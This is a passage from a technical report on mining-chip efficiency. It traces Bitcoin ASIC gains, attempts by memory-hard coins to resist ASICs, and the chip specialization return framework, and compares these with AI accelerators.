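These numbers agree well with the energy costs in the previous section. The CPU used about 3.9 million picojoules (pJ) per double hash, or roughly 1,300 pJ for each of 3,000 operations. The S9 used 98 pJ for the same double hash, or about 0.03 pJ per operation. A 32-bit addition in Horowitz's 45 nm table takes 0.1 pJ, so the S9 had almost no overhead left to remove.

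After 2013, new mining chips had to compete with older ones, and the gains were smaller. A newer process didn't guarantee success. BitFury's 55 nm chip, which its engineers laid out by hand, used 0.8 J/GH, while the 28 nm machines that HashFast and CoinTerra released a few months later used more than 1.1 J/GH. By then BitFury had deployed large numbers of its chips, which Taylor gives as one reason both companies went out of business. Other manufacturers later reached 0.7 J/GH at 28 nm, about 420 times as efficient as the GPU made on the same process node.

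### How quickly the first ASICs arrived

ASICMiner is a good test of how fast a small group can produce a specialized chip. Three Chinese founders started it in early July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier of Bitcoin ASICs. A company that controlled most of the hash rate could have controlled the ledger.

| Date | What ASICMiner had done |
|---|---|
| Early July 2012 | Founded the company |
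| Early August | Completed a first layout of the chip |
| 27 August | Raised about $160,000 by selling shares online |
| 22 September | Fixed the chip's specifications, with tape-out (sending the design to the factory) soon after |
| 28 December | Posted photographs of the chip |
| 31 January 2013 | Received boards carrying 64 chips each |
| 14 February | Ran machines at 2,000 GH/s |

The project took seven and a half months from founding to mining, and about three from the final specifications to a finished chip. It planned to install 800 boards within the next month. At 0.33 GH/s per chip, the boards would have run at about 17,000 GH/s, not far below the hash rate of the entire Bitcoin network at the time. The early investors' shares had risen 40-fold by October 2013.

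Avalon sent its chip to the factory slightly later but delivered a machine first. One of its founders had already designed a successful FPGA miner. The company paid for the chip by selling 300 machines in advance. *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, a January 2013 blog post by mrb, puts the development cost at $200,000 to $300,000. The Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik received the first machine on 30 January. According to mrb, it earned about $210 a day, enough to repay its price in less than a week.

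Butterfly Labs had started before either company and had more money. It began taking orders in June 2012 and received over $250,000 on the first day. About a week after the company stopped selling FPGA miners to focus on ASICs, mrb reported a community estimate of $2 million to $4 million in ASIC orders so far. The company chose a more advanced 65 nm process, whose masks (the patterns a factory uses to print a chip) cost about $500,000. It planned to ship in November 2012, but problems at the factory, in packaging and at the company itself delayed the chip.

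The finished chip used four to eight times as much power as Butterfly Labs had expected, so the company had to redesign all its machines. The smallest, the Jalapeno, needed two chips instead of one to reach its promised 4.5 GH/s. *Butterfly Labs' Jalapeno aims to spice up bitcoin mining*, a news article from April 2013, reports that the blogger David Perry received an early one on 20 April and measured 5 GH/s at 30 watts. This is 6 J/GH, only slightly better than ASICMiner's chip despite the much newer process. Butterfly Labs took nearly a year to deliver all its outstanding orders.

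The delay was expensive for customers. A Jalapeno would have earned about 0.7 bitcoins a day in January 2013, but only about 0.002 in late December, when far more machines were sharing the same rewards. A fourth project, bASIC, planned a 90 nm chip for November 2012 but closed and began refunding its customers.

ASICMiner's seven and a half months is therefore near the fast end of the range. The early teams could copy a circuit that already worked on FPGAs, replicate it many times and accept an inefficient first version, since even that version beat every GPU by a wide margin. ASICMiner didn't match that speed with its next chip. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* shows that it cancelled a 65 nm successor and introduced a 40 nm chip in March 2014, 15 months after its first.

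### The jump in hash rate during 2013

The network's total hash rate grew about 400-fold in 2013. Its starting level can be estimated from mrb's account of the first Avalon machine, which earned 11 of the roughly 3,600 bitcoins that miners received each day. If the machine's 66 GH/s earned that share, the whole network ran at about 22,000 GH/s, or 22 trillion hashes per second (TH/s).

The level at the end of the year follows from the difficulty setting, which is public. At a difficulty of 1, miners need about 4.3 billion hashes on average to find a block. In late December 2013 the difficulty was about 1.18 billion, and blocks were meant to arrive every 600 seconds:

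1.18 billion × 4.3 billion / 600 ≈ 8,500 TH/s

The rising price of bitcoin also contributed. It went from about $19 in January to a peak of $1,242 in November, which gave miners a reason to buy many more machines. A rough estimate of electricity use can separate the effect of more machines from that of better chips. The network drew about 6.5 megawatts in January if GPUs did all the mining, and about 17 megawatts in December if the machines then running used 2 J/GH on average. Electricity use would then have grown less than threefold, and better efficiency would account for a factor of about 150. At an average of 5 J/GH, that factor would still be about 60.

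Old hardware lost its value quickly. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the AMD GPU used $1.42 of electricity per day for each GH/s. In January, each GH/s earned about $3.20 a day. By late December, it would have earned about $0.53, even at November's peak bitcoin price. Owners who paid normal rates for electricity had to switch their GPUs off, although the GPUs worked as well as before.

### The slowdown after 2016

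Manufacturers now quote efficiency in joules per trillion hashes (J/TH). One J/GH is 1,000 J/TH, so the first ASICMiner chip used about 7,600 J/TH.

| Machine | Date | J/TH | Average gain per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASICMiner Block Erupter chip | January 2013 | 7,600 | |
| Antminer S5 | December 2014 | 511 | 4.1x |
| Antminer S9 | Mid-2016 | 98 | 3x |
| Antminer S17 Pro | April 2019 | 40 | 1.4x |
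| Antminer S21 XP Hydro | June 2024 | 12 | 1.3x |
| Antminer S23 XP Hydro | August 2026 | 8.9 | 1.15x |

Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, makes all the Antminers. The figures for the S5 and S17 Pro come from MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, a hobbyist timeline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Launches S21XP with 13.5 J/TH in Bitcoin Mining Efficiency* (2024) gives 12 J/TH for the water-cooled S21 XP and 13.5 for the air-cooled version. The newest figure is from Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S23 XP Hyd*, which lists 600 TH/s at 5,340 watts.

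The energy per hash halved about every seven months from 2013 to mid-2016, then about every three years over the following ten years. The last two rows compare water-cooled machines with the air-cooled S9, which slightly overstates the recent gains.

The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025) attributes the slowdown to maturing technology and the difficulty of making transistors smaller. Mining chips started on an old 130 nm process and had reached 3 nm by 2024. Their makers could catch up with the newest process within a few years, but after that they had to wait for each new generation like other chipmakers. The report also describes faster progress from 2023 and reproduces a forecast of 5.5 J/TH by the end of 2025.

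That forecast was too optimistic. Bitmain's best machine for early 2026, the S23 Hydro, uses 9.5 J/TH (Bitmain, *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual*, 2025), and the S23 XP Hydro still uses 60% more energy per hash than the forecast. Bitmain's competitor Bitdeer (2024) similarly expected to mass-produce 5 J/TH chips by the end of 2025, but the best machine it launched the following April uses 9.45 J/TH (Bitdeer, 2026). The figure for a bare chip excludes losses in the power supply and the rest of the machine, but these losses are unlikely to explain a nearly twofold gap.

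The machines in use are much less efficient than the best ones on sale. Cambridge surveyed mining companies with nearly half of the network's hash rate and found an average of 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, when Bitmain was announcing a 12 J/TH machine. The average was close to the efficiency of Bitmain's best model from 2020. Now that efficiency is improving more slowly, an older machine can stay profitable for years if its owner has cheap electricity.

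Growth in hash rate now comes mostly from adding machines. The network ran at 6 million TH/s in July 2017, and Cambridge's survey implies about 560 million in June 2024, a 93x increase. If the machines of 2017 were all as efficient as the S9, average efficiency improved by only 3.5x over those seven years, and the remaining 27x came from using more electricity. In 2013, efficiency gains contributed more to growth than increased electricity use did.

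Some published totals for the whole period are wrong because of unit errors. MiningBoard lists the Block Erupter at 7,440,000 J/TH and the total gain since then at about 827,000x. Both figures are a thousand times too high. The Block Erupter used 2.5 watts to produce 0.336 GH/s, which is 7.44 J/GH, or 7,440 J/TH, so the gain is about 827x. *The Hidden Message of Bitmain's S23 Rollout* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) gives a figure that is too low for the first Bitcoin ASIC, 1,200 J/TH. That is about a sixth of what ASICMiner's chip used, and machines reached that efficiency only later.

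In consistent units, the S23 XP Hydro is about 850 times as energy efficient as the first ASICMiner chip, 33,000 times as efficient as the AMD GPU and 440,000 times as efficient as the Intel CPU. It uses 8.9 pJ for a complete double hash, which is less than the energy of two reads from a small on-chip memory in Horowitz's 45 nm table.

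## Memory-heavy coins and other data-centre workloads

Bitcoin shows how much specialization gains on a task that needs almost no memory. Miners of other cryptocurrencies also profit from faster chips, but the functions they compute need more memory or more kinds of instruction. The first ASICs for Litecoin did 20 to 40 times as many hashes per joule as a GPU. The first for Ethereum did only 1.4 times as many, and the first for Monero's current function did about as well as a good CPU. The amount of memory a function needs matters less than whether that memory fits on the chip.

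### How three coins tried to keep ASICs out

Litecoin started in 2011 with a mining function called scrypt. Its founder, Charlie Lee, chose it because he thought it would better resist specialized mining, according to *Should you buy an Alpha Technology ASIC for Litecoin mining* (2014). Scrypt fills a 128-kilobyte scratchpad with data derived from the block header, then reads it back in an order that depends on the results so far. A miner can't predict which part comes next, so it has to keep the scratchpad or recompute the missing pieces. Each hashing circuit on an ASIC therefore needs memory beside it, which takes up area that a Bitcoin chip would fill with more hashing circuits. But a scratchpad this small easily fits on an ASIC next to the arithmetic circuits, according to *EIP-1057*, a proposal to change Ethereum's mining function.

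Ethash, the hash function Ethereum used from 2015, needs a dataset of more than a gigabyte, which is too large to keep on the chip. Each hash reads 128 bytes from each of 64 unpredictable places in the dataset, 8,192 bytes in all, and does little arithmetic on them, so under the roofline rule memory bandwidth limits the speed. AMD's RX 580 graphics card reads up to 256 billion bytes per second, which allows at most 31 million hashes per second (MH/s), and an ASIC with the same memory chips would have the same limit. TechPowerUp's *Bitmain Intros Antminer E3 for Ethereum, GPU Prices Could Finally Cool Down* (2018) gives the card's actual speed as about 30 MH/s.

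Monero, a currency designed for private payments, relies on varied instructions as well as memory. It adopted RandomX on 30 November 2019, according to reaster.dev. The idea, as Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes it, is to make miners execute random instructions, which a CPU is built to do. One hash works as follows:

1. The miner generates a random program of 256 instructions and translates it into the CPU's own machine code.
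2. The CPU runs the program in a loop. Each pass reads 64 bytes from a 2,080-megabyte dataset in main memory, and most other reads go to a scratchpad that fits in the CPU's cache.
3. The output determines the next random program, so a miner can't run only the programs that suit its chip.

A complete RandomX hash takes about 4.2 million instructions, including branches and high-precision floating-point operations with four rounding modes. Each program needs only one integer division because, according to the RandomX design document, ASICs can divide faster than CPUs and would benefit from frequent divisions. A chip that runs all of this efficiently needs an instruction decoder, caches and floating-point units, which makes it more or less a CPU.

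### What the first ASICs gained

Gridseed started the race to build scrypt ASICs, according to CryptoCoinsNews. Its small miner did 360,000 to 380,000 hashes per second at 8 to 10 watts in tests described in MakeUseOf's *Gridseed mini ASIC miner review and giveaway*. A mid-range GPU needed about 200 watts for the same speed, so the miner did 20 to 25 times as many hashes per joule.

In April 2014, Innosilicon was selling a 28 nm chip that did 1.8 MH/s at 13 watts. The Register's *It's spade sellers who REALLY make a killing in a gold rush* (2014) describes it as using 40 times less power than the best GPU. That would literally mean a 520-watt card, so the figure more likely refers to energy per hash. CoinDesk (2014) reported that AMD's R9 290X did about 1 MH/s when overclocked. For the chip to be 40 times more efficient per hash, that card would have to draw 290 watts, which is a realistic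 figure.

Bitcoin's first ASICs also gained 40x over a GPU, but their transistors were 130 nm and the GPU's were 28 nm. Innosilicon's scrypt chip and the AMD card were both 28 nm. Bitcoin ASICs eventually gained over 1,000x at 28 nm, with Bitmain's 2015 Antminer S7 using about 0.27 joules per billion hashes. The gain for scrypt was far smaller, although Innosilicon's chip was an early design.

Bitmain announced the first openly sold Ethash ASIC, the Antminer E3, in April 2018. It offered 180 MH/s at 800 watts for $800. BitMEX's *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* (2018) calculated that it was only 1.4 times as energy efficient as a high-end GPU. The gain per dollar was larger, partly because demand from miners had pushed up GPU prices. PC Gamer's *New Ethereum ASICs could help reduce the mining demand for graphics cards* compares the E3 with AMD's Vega 64, which did about 40 MH/s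 and cost close to $1,000. The E3 provided 5.6 times as much hash rate per dollar as the card at that price, and 2.8 times as much at the card's original price.

The first RandomX miner on open sale, Bitmain's Antminer X5, arrived in September 2023. ASIC Miner Value's *Antminer X5 (212kh/s)* lists it at 212,000 hashes per second and 1,350 watts, or 157 hashes per joule. *RandomX v2 testing*, by the RandomX developer SChernykh, lists measurements for many CPUs. A Ryzen 9 5950X desktop chip does 117 hashes per joule and a Ryzen 9 7945HX laptop chip does 318, twice as many as the X5. These CPU figures count only the chip's own power. One tester's whole computer drew about 1.6 times as much power as its CPU. If that ratio held for both chips, the X5 would do 2.1 times as many hashes per joule as a computer with the desktop chip and 0.8 times as many as one with the laptop chip.

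The X5 may not be an ASIC. CriptoNoticias reported that Riccardo Spagni, Monero's former lead developer, described it as a board of ordinary CPU cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set.

Its successor, the Antminer X9, has a clearer lead. Bitmain lists it at $5,600, a million hashes per second and 2,472 watts, and it is due to ship from July 2026. That is 405 hashes per joule, or 1.3 to 2 times the laptop chip's figure. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X launched at $649 and does about 27,000 hashes per second, so the X9 costs about a quarter as much for the same hash rate, even without counting the rest of the Ryzen computer.

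| Function | Memory needed | First ASIC on open sale | Gain per joule | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (Bitcoin) | Almost none | January 2013 | 40x | 4x |
| Scrypt (Litecoin) | 128 KB | Early 2014 | 20x to 40x | 5x |
| CryptoNight (Monero, before RandomX) | 2 MB | Early 2018 | About 90x | Unknown |
| Ethash (Ethereum) | Over 1 GB | July 2018 | 1.4x | 3x to 6x |
| RandomX (Monero) | 2 MB plus 2,080 MB | September 2023 | 0.5x to 2x | 4x for the X9 |

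The per-dollar figure for scrypt compares Innosilicon's 88 MH/s machine, at $12,000, with an older $400 AMD card. The Bitcoin figure is for ASICMiner's USB stick. These gains depended heavily on the seller, and Avalon's was 34x.

### On the chip or off it

BitMEX puts the CryptoNight ASIC's advantage over a GPU at 88x, even though CryptoNight needs 16 times as much memory as scrypt. More memory therefore doesn't always mean a smaller gain. Ethereum's proposal had estimated 50x. BitMEX calls its figures crude, and both of its hash rates for Monero look about ten times too low, though the ratio wouldn't change if both were off by the same factor.

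This is probably because a 2 MB scratchpad fits on an ASIC, while a GPU works on so many hashes at once that their scratchpads together overflow its caches and it has to use main memory. An ASIC can avoid those main-memory reads by devoting nearly all of its area to on-chip memory. Ethash made the dataset too large to fit on the chip, and the gain fell to 1.4x.

Even then, designers could improve the memory itself. The Jasminer X4, an Ethash chip from late 2021, has 5 GB of memory bonded directly to its logic. It computes 65 MH/s at about 23 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fanless Ethereum Mining Box Looks Like a PS2*. MinerCompare's *Jasminer X4 SUNLUNE JASMINER X4 ETCHASH SERVER* lists a full server at 2,500 MH/s and 1,200 watts. That is 0.48 joules per million hashes, a ninth of what the E3 used.

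The memory of Nvidia's RTX 3090, a leading GPU of the time, limits it to about 114 MH/s. At its rated 350 watts, the GPU uses 3.1 joules per million hashes, about six times as much as the Jasminer server. Lowering the GPU's power limit would have narrowed the gap. TechInsights' *SunLune Technology Jasmier X4 Ethereum Miner ASIC* documents that the logic in the Jasminer chip used an old 40 nm process, so better transistors don't explain the gain.

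### ASIC Clouds: optimizing the whole server

In 2016, Ikuo Magaki, Michael Taylor and colleagues estimated the gain for whole data centres of ASICs, which they called ASIC Clouds. They modelled 28 nm chips for Bitcoin, Litecoin, video transcoding (converting video from one format to another) and deep learning.

For each task, the team started with one accelerator circuit and tried different numbers of circuits per chip, chips per server and memory chips. It also varied the voltage in steps of 0.01 volts and rejected any server that would overheat. It then added up hardware, electricity and data-centre costs for the remaining designs to find the lowest total cost of ownership per unit of computing speed. Low voltage saves electricity but requires more silicon, so an intermediate voltage is usually cheapest overall. For video, the most energy-efficient server ran at 0.54 volts, the one with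 the cheapest hardware at 1.34 volts, and the one with the lowest total cost at 0.75 volts.

Xie, Davidson and colleagues summarize the results in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*. The gains below, per joule and per dollar of hardware, are calculated from their figures.

| Workload | Compared with | Gain per joule | Gain per dollar of hardware | Gain in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
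| Bitcoin | GPU | 820x | 540x | 1,057x |
| Litecoin | GPU | 155x | 59x | 155x |
| Video transcoding | CPU | 8,500x | 10,000x | 8,695x |
| Deep learning | GPU | 112x | 1,200x | 199x |

The total-cost gains need a correction. The GPU's total cost for deep learning, $8,499 per trillion operations per second, is less than its purchase price of $12,692. All the CPU and GPU totals fit a formula that includes three years of running costs but only about 13% of the purchase price. The ASIC totals fit a formula that includes 18 months of running costs and the full purchase price. Including the full purchase price for all the chips and expressing costs per year changes the gains to about 620x for Bitcoin, 90x for Litecoin, 6,700x for video and 250x for deep learning.

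The Bitcoin model matches real 28 nm machines better than the Litecoin model does. The modelled Bitcoin design uses 0.51 joules per billion hashes, the same as Bitmain's Antminer S5 from late 2014, though the later S7 used about half as much. The modelled Litecoin design uses 2.9 joules per million hashes, while Innosilicon's chip used 7.2, so the Litecoin model looks optimistic for its time.

Video has the largest gain even though each ASIC needs memory chips beside it. This is partly because its gain is measured against a CPU, and on that baseline Bitcoin gains 6,270x and Litecoin 704x. Software encoders may also try more ways of compressing each frame than the ASIC does, which would make the comparison unequal. A video encoder also reuses the data it reads, comparing each block of pixels with many positions in the previous frame. Heavy use of external memory limits the gain only if the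 chip does little work on each byte it fetches.

The deep learning result is weak evidence about today's AI chips. The GPU in the comparison was Nvidia's K20X from 2012, which had no matrix units. The study's figure for its performance is only about 7% of its rated 32-bit speed. The ASIC avoids most external memory reads by keeping the model's parameters on the chip, and it uses 7.7 watts per trillion operations per second. An H100, which has much newer transistors, uses about 0.7 watts per trillion operations per second at its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

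### Market size, rule changes and secret chips

Ethash's small gain can't be explained by a smaller market, which would have given chip designers less reason to specialize. Ethereum miners were earning around $8 million a day in April 2018, at roughly 20,000 new coins a day and $400 per coin. Bitcoin miners were earning about $70,000 a day in total when the first Bitcoin ASICs appeared in January 2013, and Litecoin miners earned about $280,000 a day in April 2014.

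Market size is a more plausible explanation for RandomX. Monero miners earned only about $60,000 a day when the X5 went on sale, and modern chips cost far more to develop. Xie and colleagues estimate that the masks cost $290,000 for a 130 nm chip and $5.7 million for a 16 nm chip.

Rule changes added another risk. In April 2018 Monero's developers changed CryptoNight to make existing ASICs useless for mining Monero, and the network's hash rate dropped sharply. Some users kept the old rules as a separate coin, which was worth less than Monero but had a higher hash rate because the ASICs had little else to mine.

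The threat of such a change may have led designers to choose more flexible, less efficient chips. BitMEX speculated that the E3 was one of these, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, told BitMEX he had "a very similar impression". Ethereum also planned to abandon mining, as it did in September 2022, so manufacturers had less time to recover their costs. The 1.4x gain is therefore a low estimate of what an Ethash ASIC could achieve, as the Jasminer later showed.

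Monero's developers are still changing the coin's mining algorithm. RandomX 2.0, which CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* (2026) describes as a response to the X5 and X9, came out in March 2026. It lengthens each program to 384 instructions and requests data from main memory earlier, so that fast CPUs spend less time waiting. In SChernykh's tests, CPUs did 16% to 65% more work per joule under the new version.

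Some manufacturers also mined with their chips before selling them, so the sale dates in the table may be later than the chips' first use. Monero's hash rate roughly quadrupled in 90 days in early 2018, before Bitmain offered a Monero ASIC to the public. SChernykh has suggested that the X5's chips had been mining since about 2021 and went on sale once their most profitable years were over. If so, RandomX would have resisted specialized hardware for about two years instead of four, and the fairest comparison would be with the CPUs of 2021, which the X5 beat by 1.3x to 2x.

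### Which of these tasks AI resembles

Generating text for one user is most like Ethash. A language model does 2 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and Ethash does roughly one. RandomX does about 4 instructions per byte of its main dataset, but AI needs a much smaller variety of instructions than RandomX does. A 2x to 6x gain from better memory is therefore a more relevant precedent for text generation than Bitcoin's gains.

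The Jasminer server gives a rough idea of how much efficiency is left to gain. It uses about 7 picojoules for each bit it reads, including everything else in the server. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts while reading 3.4 trillion bytes per second uses about 26 picojoules per bit. A chip that used as little energy per bit as the Jasminer could be up to 3.5 times as efficient as the H100, or less if the H100 draws below its rated power while its arithmetic units are idle.

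The match is imperfect because AI companies can store parameters in fewer bits or serve many users with each read, whereas a miner has to compute every hash exactly and can't share reads between hashes. Models are also much larger than mining datasets. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would fill 14 Jasminer chips, which would need fast links between them.

Training and reading long prompts are closer to video transcoding, because they do a lot of regular arithmetic on each byte. But GPUs now have matrix units for that arithmetic, so a custom chip can no longer make the large gains that were possible over older processors. A newer coin called Pearl comes closest to this kind of work, because its miners multiply random matrices. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports an estimate of the network's size and a 38% rise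 in GPU rental costs. Pearl's miners use GPUs, which may be because matrix units leave an ASIC little to gain or because the coin is too new for anyone to have finished a custom chip.

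## Separating better design from better transistors

After the first generation, specialized chips have improved mostly through more and better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded this in 2019 after estimating how much of each chip's gain came from its transistors and crediting the rest to design. In Bitcoin mining, moving from CPUs to custom chips brought about 1,000x more speed per unit of area, and several years of redesign then added about 2x. They also forecast an "accelerator wall", a level at which specialized chips would stop improving once transistors did. Bitcoin miners have since passed that level, largely because transistors kept improving.

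### Estimating what transistors contribute

For two chips A and B, the chip specialization return (CSR) splits the gain of one over the other into a design part and a physical part:

gain of A over B = (CSR of A / CSR of B) × (physical potential of A / physical potential of B)

The gain on the left comes from published measurements. Physical potential has to come from a model, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It has three parts:

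1. **Number of transistors.** Makers of specialized chips often don't publish this, so the model estimates it as 4.99 billion × (A/N²)^0.877, where A is the chip's area in mm² and N is the process node in nanometres. Because the exponent is below 1, going from 28 nm to 14 nm gives a chip of the same size 3.4 times as many transistors, not 4 times.
2. **Power.** A chip that ran all its transistors at full speed could overheat, so the model limits how many are active. On the newest nodes, doubling the power budget adds only about a third more active transistors.
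3. **Speed and energy of each transistor.** These come from published scaling equations and, for 5 nm, from an industry projection.

The power limit matters a lot for large chips. By this model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times as much work per second as a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but an 800-watt limit cuts that to about 300 times.

### Results in four fields

| Field | Chips compared | Gain in speed | Change in CSR |
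|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | ASICs, 130 to 16 nm | 510x per unit of area | 1.7x |
| Video decoding | ASICs, 180 to 28 nm | Up to 64x | Below 1x for the fastest chips |
| Game graphics | GPUs, 65 to 16 nm | 13x to 16x | 1.0x to 1.6x |
| Image recognition | FPGAs, 28 and 20 nm | 9x to 24x | Up to 6x |

For Bitcoin, physical resources account for 307x of the 510x. The figure of almost 600x comes from a second chart in the paper, which also covers CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs.

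The fastest video decoder, from 2017, was 64 times as fast as the 2006 baseline chip and had about 36 times as many transistors. Dividing the speedup by the increase in transistors leaves a factor of less than 2, and faster transistors more than account for that. By this measure, the 2017 design used its transistors slightly less effectively than the baseline design did.

The graphics results come from 24 games. The first GPU design on a new process always had a lower CSR than the last design on the old one, and later designs recovered the loss. Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal generation had about the same CSR as its 65 nm Tesla generation.

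Neural networks were the exception. Researchers had been putting two image-recognition models, AlexNet and VGG-16, on FPGAs for only about four years and were still finding better designs. One team used the Winograd transform, which reduces the arithmetic in small image filters. But the fastest designs got their extra speed by using more of the FPGA's circuits, with no further rise in CSR.

In a summary for Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain why returns fade. A task like Bitcoin's hash function leaves little room for new ideas, a highly parallel task gains mainly from extra units, and designs for a well-studied task converge. The same properties make a task suitable for a specialized chip.

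Bitcoin had one notable algorithmic improvement after ASICs arrived. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) describes a hashing circuit that needs fewer logic gates when the mining software prepares its inputs in a certain way. It saves up to 20%, and a manufacturer can only gain this once.

### One large step

The size of the step from CPUs to ASICs follows from two of the paper's figures. The best ASIC was about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the baseline CPU, and about 600 times as fast as the weakest ASIC:

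600,000 / 600 = 1,000

The baseline CPU was an AMD Athlon 64, a line AMD launched on a 130 nm process. The first mining ASICs used the same node, so better transistors probably explain little of the 1,000x gain. The whole gain then splits into 1,000x from changing the type of chip, 2x from later design and 300x from later physical resources.

Energy efficiency made a similar jump. In Taylor's figures, the first ASICs used about 500 times less energy per hash than a CPU, even though the CPU had newer transistors. CSR for energy efficiency then fell as manufacturers went from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, faster than designers could learn to use the new transistors well. CSR rose again between 28 nm and 16 nm.

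Fuchs and Wentzlaff also looked at how far specialization could go in theory. At the extreme, a circuit would calculate nothing and look up every answer in a table. A function of two 32-bit numbers would need a table with 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion, so real designs have to be far less specialized than a full lookup table.

One study simulated accelerators for 16 tasks, including sorting, encryption and matrix multiplication, and varied the manufacturing process from 45 nm to 5 nm, the number of parallel units and the simplicity of the circuits. Parallel units contributed most to speed, and better transistors contributed most to energy efficiency. Both gains depend on progress in manufacturing, since parallel units need more transistors.

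### The Bitcoin forecast and real miners

For the forecast, Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the best chips at each level of physical potential, fitted a curve to them and extended it to 5 nm, which they expected to be the final process. They fitted both a straight line, where performance keeps rising in step with potential, and a logarithmic curve, where each doubling of potential adds only a fixed amount. The two give a range for the gains that remained in 2019:

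| Field | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | 2x to 20x | 1.4x to 5x |
| Video decoding | 3x to 130x | 1.2x to 14x |
| Game graphics | 1.4x to 2.5x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 2.1x to 3.4x | 2.7x to 3.5x |

For Bitcoin's energy efficiency, the logarithmic curve ended at 24.4 billion hashes per joule and the straight line at 82.1 billion. According to the paper, the logarithmic curve generally fits energy data better, so 24.4 billion was closer to a central forecast and 82.1 billion to an upper limit.

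Dividing 1,000 by a machine's joules per trillion hashes (J/TH) gives GH/J.

| Machine | Announced | J/TH | GH/J | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S21 | 2023 | 17.5 | 57 | 5 nm |
| Antminer S21 XP Hydro | 2024 | 12 | 83 | 5 nm or newer |
| SEALMINER A2 | 2024 | 16.5 | 61 | 4 nm |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | 2025 | 9.5 | 105 | Not stated |
| SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 2026 | 9.45 | 106 | Not stated |

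The S21 is the cleanest test of the two forecasts. The mining retailer D-Central identifies its chip as a 5 nm design. The S21's efficiency, as listed by Hashrate Index (2024), is 2.3 times the lower forecast and 70% of the upper one. Even the average machine in use in June 2024 did 35 GH/J, by Cambridge's estimate of 28.2 J/TH, so the lower forecast was clearly too pessimistic.

The S21 XP Hydro is almost exactly at the upper limit, but sources disagree about which process it uses. nicosmid's *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining* lists the whole S21 series as 5 nm and Bitdeer's SEALMINER machines as 4 nm, while D-Central's *Is China Catching Up?* describes the S21 XP as "sub-5nm". So it's unclear whether any 5 nm machine has reached the limit.

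The S23 Hydro and the A4 Ultra Hydro exceed the upper limit by 28% and 29%. The limit may still hold for 5 nm chips, because newer processes have followed. TechInsights' *MicroBT KF1978E ASIC Miner Samsung SF3E GAA Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* documents a mining chip made on an early version of Samsung's 3 nm process, and *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes 2 nm as available.

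Lower voltage probably helped too. The forecast assumed a clock speed of 1,400 MHz and the usual voltage for each process, but a miner can run its chips slower and at lower voltage to save energy. In a 2025 announcement, Bitdeer reported 9.7 J/TH for its SEAL03 chip only in an "ultra power-saving mode" at low voltage. The table also slightly understates the real chips' efficiency, because their figures are for whole machines, which lose some power outside the chip.

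None of this suggests that mining chips are better designed than they were. The forecast implies that the best chip in the original data achieved about 17 GH/J, so the S21 is a 3.4x improvement. The straight line, which roughly assumes that designers keep using transistors as well as before, allowed 5x. The logarithmic curve failed because it assumed that better transistors would soon stop producing gains. The drop in CSR between 110 nm and 28 nm may have caused this error by making a temporary problem look like a permanent trend.

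Industry accounts agree that design changed little. According to Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines*, ASICs have used mostly the same blueprint since 2014, and the largest efficiency gains came from the chip manufacturer TSMC. D-Central likewise credits almost all of the improvement from the S9 to the S21 XP to manufacturing. It estimates the improvement at roughly 10x, but judging by the machines' ratings, it is 7x to 8x.

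### Weaknesses of the method

The forecasts depend heavily on which curve is used. Both curves fit the same past chips, but their limits for video decoder speed at 5 nm differ by a factor of 25. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning.

The data on AI are also thin, covering about 20 FPGA designs for two image-recognition models on two neighbouring processes. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that this field is harder to predict than graphics. Their limit for it, 86 to 112 billion operations per joule, applies only to FPGAs. Nvidia's H100, made on a 5 nm-class process, peaks at about 1,400 billion 16-bit operations per joule. AI still had another change of chip type to come, from rewirable circuits to fixed matrix units, and the gain from it couldn't be predicted from a curve fitted to FPGAs.

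Number formats cause a different problem, because the model of physical potential covers transistors, power and clock speed but not how many bits each operation handles. If a designer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the chip typically does twice as many operations with the same transistors, and its CSR doubles. That is a real design gain if the neural network works equally well with 8 bits. But it makes CSR hard to compare across AI chips, and designers can't repeat it for long, since 4 bits can be halved only twice. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), specialization such as support for shorter formats has raised computing power per dollar by up to a factor of ten, which could be more than the whole 6x rise in CSR on FPGAs.

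CSR may also understate what designers contribute through parallelism. Extra parallel units count as a physical resource, yet *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* attributes most of the speedup in specialized chips to parallelism that specialization makes possible. A CPU with 36 times as many transistors would not decode a video 36 times as fast. Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that even keeping CSR constant is difficult as chips grow more complex. So when CSR is flat, designers have still kept a growing number of transistors busy, and a general-purpose chip might have gained less from them.

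### Google's objection and other later evidence

The most direct challenge comes from Google's chip designers. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, write that TPUs "have hurdled the Accelerator Wall". Between 2017 and 2025, the peak speed of a pod, Google's term for a complete TPU supercomputer, rose 3,600x. They don't calculate a CSR, but their figures allow a rough breakdown:

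| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
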